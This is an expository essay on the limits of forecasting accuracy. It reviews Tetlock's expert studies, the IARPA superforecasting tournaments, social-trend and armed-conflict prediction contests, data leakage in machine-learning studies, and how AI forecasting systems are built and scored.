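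*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. Big Think gives the often repeated figure of 82,361, which probably counts the three probabilities in each forecast separately.

Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately. *Discrimination* is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, and later papers measure it as *resolution*. For yes/no questions, calibration and resolution are both parts of the Brier score. Sort N forecasts into groups by stated probability, so that group k contains nₖ forecasts of pₖ, and let ȳₖ be the share of events in that group that occurred. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the breakdown as

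BS = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − ȳₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + (ȳ − ȳ²)

The first sum is calibration error and the second is resolution. The last term is the score of someone who always states the base rate, so dividing by it gives

R² = (resolution − calibration error) / (ȳ − ȳ²)

A forecaster beats the base rate only by gaining more from telling cases apart than they lose by stating the wrong probabilities.

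Collins reports that the experts did only slightly better than a rule that gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, though they did much better than Berkeley undergraduates. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields, and years of experience made no difference. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts. Statistical models that estimated how each outcome depends on earlier values, including those of related variables, beat them by a wide margin. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) notes that simple models often beat human intuition in other areas too, from graduate admissions to parole violations.

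The models' success suggests that the experts forecast much less accurately than the data allowed, since they could presumably have consulted the same past figures. They also had little reason to do their best. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, so their public reputations were not at stake. Collins suspects that they gave many answers without much thought.

### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

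Tetlock and his colleagues wrote in 2023 that the book showed experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They rejected the usual summary of the book, that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The science writer Jonah Lehrer had gone further than that summary, writing that the experts picked the right answer less than a third of the time, so the chimpanzee would have beaten the vast majority of them.

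Tetlock's "chimpanzee" gave every outcome the same probability, so the joke about throwing darts also misdescribes the comparison. Equal probabilities are much harder to beat than a real dart. A forecast for a question with three outcomes can be scored by adding up the squared errors on all three, where lower is better. Equal probabilities then always score (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.67. A forecaster who throws a dart and treats the outcome it hits as certain scores 0 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.33.

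An expert who knows a good deal can still score worse than a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability, if the expert is overconfident. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and the expert's favourite occurs 45% of the time, well above chance, but the expert always gives it 60% and the other two 20% each. The expert's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 when the favourite occurs and 1.04 when it doesn't, which averages 0.68. Equal probabilities would score 0.67, and forecasts of 45%, 27.5% and 27.5% would average 0.65.

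One of Tetlock's main findings was that experts were overconfident. Although they scored about the same as random guessing, they may have distinguished likely from unlikely outcomes better than chance and lost most of the benefit through poor calibration. Better calibration might have recovered some of that loss without any new knowledge of politics.

### One big idea or many

The experts' credentials didn't predict their accuracy, but their style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Hedgehogs* know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while *foxes* know many small things, distrust grand theories and tolerate conflicting evidence. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs.

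Foxes were also more willing than hedgehogs to change their minds. Tetlock had asked the experts in advance how likely an event would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if it was wrong. He used these answers to calculate how much a surprise should have shifted their confidence. Foxes shifted theirs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%.

Open-mindedness became a disadvantage when Tetlock asked some of the experts to consider detailed scenarios. When experts judged whether Canada would break up, their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. When he split the outcomes into many combinations of election results, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes, who could imagine each story too easily. After the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1 again, they were no more accurate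 than the hedgehogs.

The hedgehogs did nearly as well as the foxes when Tetlock averaged each group's forecasts. The hedgehogs' averaged forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' averaged forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes. The hedgehogs' views were extreme in different directions, so much of their error cancelled out.

### Forecasts of up to 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few experts to forecast much further ahead, and by 2022 he could score their answers. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change or regions secede. Between a quarter and a third of each group were specialists in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. They spent about a minute on each country.

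The table shows their Brier scores. "No change" means giving every event a probability of zero. The base-rate forecaster has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known in 1997 how many borders would change by 2022.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
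| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the generalists. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were well calibrated, so almost all of the specialists' lead came from better resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Pooled over the three time spans, the specialists' scores correspond to an R² of about 0.56 and the generalists' to 0.25. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where their R² was 0.24 and the generalists' was 0.28.

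*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that nuclear proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider can miss important things. Tetlock and colleagues similarly argue that building a bomb follows well-understood engineering principles, while nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a region will secede. If so, expertise helps with long-range forecasts when a slow physical process, such as enriching uranium, limits what can happen.

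The evidence for this is thin, though. All the proliferation events came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and fewer than twenty specialists took part. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and time span as separate observations, although a nuclear test by Pakistan in 1998 determines the outcome of several of them. The specialists also agreed, perhaps for good reasons, that South Asia and North Korea were the places to worry about, so their forecasts rested partly on the same judgment.

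A single run of history can reveal little about risk, as Tetlock and colleagues' questions about nuclear war show. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, while generalists put it at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If the true risk had been 5% a year, a forecaster who knew this would have put the chance at 1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72% and scored a very poor 0.52. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the risk was that high or a billion times lower.

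### The IARPA tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament between academic research teams to find out which methods produce the best political forecasts. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions in the tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

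The intelligence community chose the questions, and all teams got the same ones. One was whether the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Others concerned oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed, and their score was the average over all the days it was open, so early accuracy counted. IARPA's version of the Brier score sums the squared errors on every possible outcome. It runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question scores 0.5.

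The project also ran an experiment by randomly assigning most participants to different working conditions. Mellers and colleagues report on the first two years and 199 questions. Some participants took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams of up to 25 that shared news and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people it called *superforecasters*, into five elite teams.

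The table gives the second year's average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training modestly improved the forecasts of people who worked alone, and the benefit lasted for months. Teamwork helped more, especially close to the outcome. Training and teamwork both improved calibration and resolution, at least in the second year. People still revised their forecasts too little. When they gave an outcome a 100% chance in the first fifth of a question's duration, they were right only about 70% of the time.

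The project's largest gain in accuracy came from how it combined forecasts. According to the 2014 paper by Tetlock and colleagues, recruiting better forecasters, training them and putting them in teams or prediction markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10%, while statistical combination added 35% over a plain average. These percentages can't be added together because they use different comparisons. The best method beat the plain average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%, and it was on the right side of 50% for 86% of all daily forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a typical individual as being on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% by chance.

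The best method gave more weight to better forecasters and to recent forecasts, and then pushed the weighted average towards 0 or 1, a step called *extremizing*. This step helps because a plain average is too cautious whenever forecasters know different things. For example, if two people start from even odds and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%, their average is 70%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 7:3 × 7:3 = 49:9, and say 84%.

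### Superforecasters

If the top 2% had been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen towards the average in the second. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 paper by Mellers and another group of colleagues, reports no such fall in either of two consecutive years.

Luck can therefore explain only a small part of the superforecasters' advantage, but effort and working conditions may have contributed along with skill. Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. They also worked with other very good forecasters, and their flattering title may have motivated them. The project did not assign people to these conditions at random, so nobody knows how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same teammates and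 effort.

Superforecasters' lead over professionals is less certain than their lead over other volunteers. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* repeats the common claim that they outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the available studies, calls the usual figure of 30% for this advantage a misconception, because it comes from a comparison that involved the project's best method of combining forecasts. The reviewers found surprisingly few studies that compare skilled generalists with specialists. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

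Even superforecasters missed some events badly. On 1 September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the share of four-month periods in which such incidents had occurred, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a deadly confrontation. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams, despite their better methods, did worse on this question than untrained individuals (1.44 against 1.31, where higher is worse). Their initial estimates were not mistaken if the true risk was about 20%.

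Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021) gives combined results for many such cases. The company, which grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with the users of its public website. On questions where the users had put 100% on the wrong outcome, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 1.22, which corresponds to putting 78% on the wrong outcome. Picking questions on which the public was completely wrong favours surprising events, so these figures are weak evidence about accuracy in general. But they suggest that the same events often surprise both the most skilled forecasters and the public, much as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge made poor predictions for the same families.

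### Less noise

According to Commoncog, the prevailing theory when Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner published *Superforecasting* in 2015 was that superforecasters succeeded by overcoming the biases of quick, intuitive thought. In 2021 Ville Satopää, Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague revised this explanation in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They used a statistical model to divide the gains in accuracy among changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low across many questions. Information is variation in a person's probabilities that tracks what later happens. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when someone says 60% one day and 75% another from the same evidence. They found that reducing noise accounted for much of the improvement from training, from teamwork and from selecting the best forecasters.

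Noise worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score even when the probabilities are right on average. Missing the true probability by ε adds ε² to the expected score, so probabilities that scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.2 add 0.04. For an event with even odds, this raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.29. Averaging the forecasts of ten such people with independent noise cuts the added 0.04 to 0.004, but averaging any number of forecasts leaves the 0.25 unchanged.

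So reducing noise brings forecasters closer to the best accuracy their information allows, but doesn't raise that limit. A machine that always gave the same answer to the same evidence would have an advantage over a single person, but a much smaller one over an average of many people, because averaging removes most of the noise. To improve further, a forecaster has to find more information or draw more from what they have.

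The 25-year study hints at how far ahead more information stops helping. Its researchers compared plain averaging, which removes noise, with a more complex method meant to combine what different people knew. The complex method was more accurate at 5 and 10 years, but plain averaging was slightly more accurate at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that at 25 years people disagreed mainly because of noise and no longer because they knew different things. The difference was small, and the sample was hardly large enough to settle the matter.

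### How far ahead people can see

In a 2015 paper, Mellers and colleagues expressed the superforecasters' advantage in terms of how far ahead they could forecast. As the Hindustan Times summarised the result in 2026, superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Other sources give different figures. AI Impacts quotes a statement that superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than ordinary forecasters at 100, and Tetlock, in his slides *How much better can we get*, compares superforecaster teams at 400 days with ordinary forecasters at 150. The advantage in time thus ranges from a factor of 2.7 to 5, depending on the measure and on whether one counts individuals or teams.

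Expressing an advantage in accuracy as a number of days can make it sound larger than it is. If forecasts hardly improve between 300 and 60 days before an event, a forecaster who is only slightly more accurate can do as well at 300 days as others do at 60. The scores from the tournament's second year are easier to interpret. Superforecasters in the first week of a question (0.25) did about as well as untrained individuals in its last week (0.26). At the start of a question, superforecasters made a little over half as much error as untrained individuals.

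But superforecasters also cut their error by almost three-quarters between the first week and the last, from 0.25 to 0.07, with no change in their ability. At the start, they mostly lacked news. Some of that information may have already existed, for instance in a minister's private plans, and a forecaster with better sources could have had it sooner. Some of it, such as the stabbing at sea, depended on events that hadn't happened yet. The scores don't show how much of the error came from each kind of missing information.

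In the 25-year study, the Brier score for borders worsened from 0.06 at five years to 0.15 at 25, partly because more borders change over the longer period, which raises the score even if forecasters are equally skilled. R², which adjusts for this, was about a third for borders at both five and ten years, then fell to a little over 0.1 at 25. For the specialists in nuclear proliferation, R² was about 0.67 at ten years and 0.5 at 25. Their accuracy at five years couldn't be measured because only one of the 42 proliferation questions had come true by then.

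Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to these scores and projected them forward. They estimated that forecasts about borders would do no better than a coin toss soon after 50 years, while the proliferation specialists would still be ahead after a century. A curve through three points is weak evidence. The projections also assume that error keeps growing, which needn't be true of questions about whether something will happen by a given date. With a constant risk of 3% a year, the chance that an event has occurred passes 50% after 23 years and reaches 95% after a century, so the question gets harder at first and then easier. Predicting the year of the event would stay hard.

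Few other scored forecasts look so far ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that past predictions were often too vague to judge now. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity's survival. The specialists remained more pessimistic, particularly about the long-run risks from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. Events will not settle most of that disagreement for decades.

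The tournaments therefore mainly showed that near-term forecasts could be improved. Their questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, while the experts in Tetlock's book had looked up to five years ahead and could not revise their forecasts. The questions also differed, so the tournaments don't show that anyone could have beaten those experts at their own task. They do show that the best accuracy previously observed on short-range political questions was low partly because nobody had tried hard to improve it. Within two years, selection, teamwork and better averaging had greatly reduced the error. AI systems have since come close to skilled human forecasters on questions of this type, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a human forecaster. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no one knew how close research had come to the best possible accuracy.

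### Who chooses the questions

All these scores depend on which questions the organisers asked. Tetlock and colleagues say they looked for a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. They didn't ask who would be president of the United States in 25 years, which nobody could know, or whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb, since the answer was obvious. For their long-range study, they wanted outcomes that changed in 5% to 25% of cases.

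Sceptics object that the choice of questions biases the results. If researchers pick slow-moving matters with known warning signs, some forecasters will look skilled, but the results will tell us little about revolutions or financial crises. The choice of questions can also make experts look worse than they are. Collins reports that the economist Bryan Caplan argued that Tetlock's book was too hard on its experts because it left out easy questions. Had Tetlock offered a growth rate of a million per cent as a possible outcome, the experts would have rejected it, while random guessing would have treated it as being as likely as any other.

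Some figures are more sensitive to the choice of questions than others. The specialists' 25-year proliferation forecasts had a Brier score of 0.05 on 42 questions. If we added 158 questions about countries like Iceland, to which everyone correctly gives a probability of zero, the Brier score would drop to about 0.01, which looks like a huge improvement. R² would rise only from 0.52 to 0.57, because the base-rate forecaster's score would drop too. Adding questions on which nobody can beat the base rate would affect R² more, pulling it towards zero.

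Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right, but they deny that the proliferation specialists beat the generalists because the cases were easy. The specialists still did better when the researchers counted only the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers, and when they added Iran alone, or Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This is a good answer to the claim that the specialists had no skill, though counting only the countries where the event happened favours anyone who gives high probabilities.

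It doesn't answer the broader objection, because we can't infer how predictable politics is from the fact that some people forecast better than others on a chosen set of questions, just as we couldn't infer how predictable lives are from the R² for six outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues could address that problem by trying nearly everything in the survey, but there is no list of all possible political questions from which to draw a random sample. Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and optimists take turns nominating questions, each trying to prove the other wrong. That would make the sample fairer, but it would still leave out events that neither side had thought to ask about.

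## Forecasts of social change and armed conflict

Most questions in the political tournaments were about single events, which one person's decision can settle. National averages and annual war deaths combine the behaviour of many people, so the effects of chance on individuals should partly cancel out. This might make whole societies easier to predict than single events or single lives. Researchers have tested this in forecasting contests on American social trends and deaths in armed conflict.

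### Social trends during the pandemic

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports on two tournaments that psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of social scientists could choose which of 12 monthly US series to forecast. The series covered life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and attitudes towards Asian Americans, African Americans and women's careers. For each of the three attitudes, one series measured openly stated views and another implicit associations.

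In the first round, 86 teams received data up to March 2020 and forecast every month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second round, 120 teams, some of them from the first round, received six more months of data and forecast the remaining six months.

The organisers scored the forecasts by *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which divides a team's average error by the average change from one month to the next in the historical data:

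MASE = mean |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the forecast months / mean |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the past months

If support for a party previously moved by an average of one point a month, a team that misses by three points on average has a MASE of 3. A good forecast can score above 1, because the denominator measures changes over only one month. If a series moves in random steps, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of months, so even the best possible forecast would have an expected MASE of about 2.4 over twelve months and 1.8 over six. In the first round, however, the teams' average MASE was above 3 for seven of the 12 series. The pandemic explains part of this, since the denominators come from calmer years.

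Comparing the teams with other forecasts for the same months is more informative. The organisers made such forecasts with three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. They applied these methods to randomly chosen parts of the past data, so a careful analyst could probably have done better with them.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
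| Months forecast | 12 | 6 |
| Series with an average MASE clearly above 1 | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Series on which the teams clearly beat all three simple methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In the first round, 802 members of the public also made forecasts from the same data. The social scientists were significantly more accurate on four series (life satisfaction, polarisation and both measures of attitudes to women's careers) and no better on the other eight. The evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction.

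Teams that used the historical data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition, and the latter made about 40% of the forecasts. In the first round, forecasts made without data were no more accurate than the public's. Simpler statistical models beat complex ones. Teams that had published on the topic or taken part in an earlier tournament also did better, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy. All the measured differences between teams and methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than differences between the series being forecast. Only one of the first round's top teams was among the winners of the second, so the best teams' lead was much less stable than the superforecasters'.

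The forecasts had larger errors in the first six months (an average MASE of 3.16) than in the last six (2.59), although errors usually grow with time. Many teams had started from the latest figures and expected little change. Several series then moved sharply early in the pandemic and later drifted back towards their old levels, which were closer to what these teams had forecast.

The tournaments therefore don't show how predictable social trends are in normal times. They cover one country and one year, and the pandemic affected all 12 series at once, so these were far from 12 independent tests. The Collaborative chose topics on which theories predicted effects of disease or isolation. Those theories apparently helped little, even though the teams knew the pandemic had begun.

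### Predicting deaths in war

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a project at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), has organised two contests to predict armed conflict. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) introduces the first, which attracted 15 teams. For each month, teams predicted *changes* in the number of deaths from fighting that involves a government, measured on a logarithmic scale. They did this for African countries, for grid cells about 55 km wide, or for both. Forecasts were due in September 2020 and covered October 2020 to March 2021, so nobody could have known the answers.

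*United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) scored the entries by mean squared error and by a new measure, TADDA, which is the absolute error plus a penalty for predicting the wrong direction. In the country forecasts for October 2020, every entry beat the organisers' benchmark model on all the main measures, but every entry scored worse on TADDA than a baseline that predicted no change anywhere. Two entries beat this baseline in the forecasts for grid cells.

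A model that does worse than "no change" on such a measure may still contain useful information. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of an increase of 2 on the logarithmic scale and a 90% chance of no change. A forecaster who knows this and predicts the expected value, 0.2, has an average absolute error of 0.36, while one who always predicts "no change" has an average of only 0.20. The informed forecaster does better on squared error, but only slightly, with an average of 0.36 against 0.40. The median forecast minimizes expected absolute error, and the median is no change unless escalation alone or de-escalation alone is more likely than not.

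In a summary for PRIO, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) conclude that some changes can be predicted months ahead, but that there is probably a limit to how predictable conflicts are because they are inherently uncertain. The contest could not measure that limit. Its results depended heavily on a few places, because violence rose abruptly in Mali and in Ethiopia's Tigray region in February 2021, and fell sharply in Mozambique.

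### The second contest

In the second contest, teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast the number of deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. The country forecasts now covered the whole world, and the grid-cell forecasts covered Africa and the Middle East. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 entries from 13 teams.

The organisers now asked for a whole probability distribution instead of a single number. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both have an expected value of 1.2, but only the second is a warning of a possible war. One of the measures, the *continuous ranked probability score*, extends the Brier score to such forecasts:

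CRPS = Σₖ (P(Y ≤ k) − 1[y ≤ k])²

Here Y is the uncertain number of deaths, y is the actual number, and 1[y ≤ k] is 1 if y is at most k and 0 otherwise. The forecaster gives a probability that there will be at most k deaths, for every k from zero upwards. The score adds up the squared errors of these probabilities, so lower is better.

In February 2025, partway through the forecasting year, PRIO reported that the organisers' benchmark, Conflictology, ranked first for both countries and grid cells. Conflictology derives its forecasts from past fatalities. An *observed Markov model*, described in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), was a close second for countries. Such models estimate how likely a country is to move from one state, such as peace or war, to another.

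*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) presents the most successful entry for grid cells. Their model first estimates the probability of any deaths in a cell, then how many there would be. They report that it beat benchmarks based on conflict history in nearly all comparisons, but only by small margins.

Small differences are to be expected because fewer than 0.4% of monthly cell observations contain any deaths. Almost any method predicts the peaceful cells correctly, and these dominate the average. Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated data to argue that the small gains reflect a sizable improvement in places with conflict. Their model also clearly beat the benchmarks when they counted only countries and years with violence. But, as with the nuclear forecasts, counting only such cases favours any model that tends to predict more violence.

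### Why wars are easier to follow than to foresee

Forecasts of war can look very accurate because war and peace tend to persist. Suppose that each month a country at peace has a 0.5% chance of entering a war, and a country at war has a 5% chance of returning to peace. In the long run, about 9% of countries are at war at any time. A forecaster who knows only these rates and which countries are at war today gives each country at war a 95% chance of being at war next month, and each country at peace a 0.5% chance.

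The expected R² of this forecast is (1 − 0.005 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.89. All of this apparent accuracy comes from knowing which countries are at war now. The forecaster can't tell which peaceful country will enter a war next or which war will end next, so R² is zero both among countries now at peace and among those now at war. At h months ahead, R² is 0.945²ʰ, which falls to about 0.26 after a year because more countries will have moved between peace and war by then.

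In practice, forecasters know more than this about which peaceful countries are at risk. Suppose 20 of 182 peaceful countries are fragile and have a monthly risk of 4%, while the other 162 have a risk of 0.07%. The fragile countries account for nearly nine out of ten new wars, so identifying them is valuable. Yet R² among the peaceful countries is only about 0.03, as in the eviction example.

Poverty, weak institutions and ethnic exclusion can identify a fragile country, but they change too slowly to indicate the month or even the year when fighting will start. Mittermaier and colleagues explain that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt. Among inputs that change quickly, the most useful are records of recent violence, which also reflect grievances and plans that no dataset contains, but these records don't exist before a first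 outbreak.

Modellers also have few outbreaks to learn from, and the causes of one generation's wars may not apply to the next. Whether a war starts often depends on decisions made in private. Two governments can exchange similar threats while one is bluffing and the other has already ordered an attack. Later events may also change the outcome. When PRIO published projections of war deaths in 2026, Hegre cautioned that diplomacy, peacebuilding and outside intervention could change the course of conflicts.

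Because large wars tend to persist, a forecast can predict much of the world's total conflict deaths without foreseeing any new war. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on a newer forecasting model, reports that 77 countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166, more than three times as many as any other country. The war there was already more than two years old, so anyone who expected it to continue would have predicted a large part of the total.

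### Near-perfect results that did not hold up

Several published studies once seemed to show that machine learning could predict civil wars almost perfectly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, re-examined 12 papers on the subject and found errors in four. These were the only four that claimed complex models were better than *logistic regression*, a much older method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs.

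The problem was *leakage*, which means that the model receives information a real forecaster would not have had. For instance, if researchers assign years to training and testing at random, a model may train on the second and fourth years of a war and then "predict" the third. Leakage can also occur when researchers fill in missing values. If they estimate a country's missing income figure partly from whether the country was at war, the estimate can reveal the answer to the model.

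After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. This removes the main evidence that more sophisticated methods had found strong patterns that older ones had missed. Logistic regression can still identify countries at higher risk, so civil wars are not completely unpredictable.

The ViEWS organisers, by contrast, believe that complex models are the best individual models for predicting changes in fatalities. Both conclusions could be right, because predicting monthly changes in deaths is a different task from predicting civil wars, and the contests used different data. The contests' forecasts of the future deserve more trust than tests on past data, because outcomes that haven't happened yet can't leak into the models.

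### What aggregation cancels

Averaging over many people removes chance variation that is separate for each person, but not variation they all share. Suppose the change in each person's life satisfaction over a year is the sum of a personal part with a standard deviation of 2 points and a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3. The shared part accounts for only 2% of the variance in one person's change. In an average over 10,000 people, the standard deviation of the personal part shrinks to 2/√10,000 = 0.02 points while that of the shared part stays at 0.3, so the shared part accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the average.

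Aggregation therefore helps a great deal when the shared part is a slow trend, but much less when it is the effect of a pandemic. The Collaborative's teams predicted one slow trend, the gradual change in attitudes to women's careers, relatively well. When people copy one another, as in the Music Lab, a small early difference can also spread across the whole group.

In war, individual unpredictability may barely average out, because a few leaders can start or stop the fighting for millions of people. Combining places seems to help somewhat. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues found that forecasts were generally better for countries than for grid cells, though with caveats. Forecasting a country's total still requires predicting whether there will be a war, though not which towns the fighting will reach.

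When many outcomes share a shock, news about its cause can improve many forecasts at once. Teams that took part in both of the Collaborative's rounds forecast the same six months again with newer data, and their average MASE fell from 2.54 to 1.99. Forecasts of a coming war might similarly improve with news of what a few leaders intend. Mittermaier and colleagues suspect that some of the apparent randomness of conflict is due to missing data of this kind, although leaders who have not yet decided what to do have no settled intention to discover.

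## AI forecasters and the remaining room for improvement

During 2026, AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about current affairs that resolve within a few months. How much further they improve will be evidence about the limit on forecasting accuracy. If the best humans are already close to that limit, AI forecasters will level off at or slightly above human accuracy, even as the underlying models become more capable. If AI systems become much more accurate than the best humans, some of the error that looked like chance in the tournaments must have come from ignorance or poor reasoning.

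### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program called a *scaffold* that leads the model through a research process. The details differ, but a typical system works like this:

1. The model splits the question into smaller ones and searches the web and the news for each. What it finds in one search shapes the next.
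2. It looks for a base rate, such as how often governments in a similar position have fallen.
3. It writes an argument for each outcome and states a probability.
4. The program repeats the process several times, often with models from different companies, and takes the median or has another model reconcile the estimates.
5. A formula corrects for habitual over- or underconfidence.

For the third step, the forecasting website Metaculus tells its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each possible answer. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly.

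The correction in the last step is often *Platt scaling*. The developer fits two numbers, a and b, to the system's past forecasts and uses them to convert each new probability p into a corrected one, p′:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p))

With a = 0 and b = 1.5, recalibration changes a forecast of 80% to 89%, similar to the extremizing that the Good Judgment Project used. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, reports that recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016.

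In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It estimated 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Its reasons included the fact that more than 200 viruses cause colds and the tight timetable of the main project to stop them. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, although forecasters who read the same sources can make the same mistakes.

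The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, describes the speed and breadth of this research as AI's main advantage over people. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. Few human forecasters would have had this information. Some of the AI systems' accuracy therefore comes from having more inputs, which raises the ceiling on accuracy given the data, and only some comes from reasoning better about the same inputs.

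### Scoring forecasts without leaking the answers

Testing these systems on past events is quick but unreliable, because a language model may have read about the outcomes during training, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. Searches can also return pages written after the event. The same kind of leakage produced the near-perfect predictions of civil war. Metaculus's analysts distrust several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because those claims relied on questions that had already resolved. The two main benchmarks, ForecastBench and FutureEval, use only questions about events that haven't happened yet.

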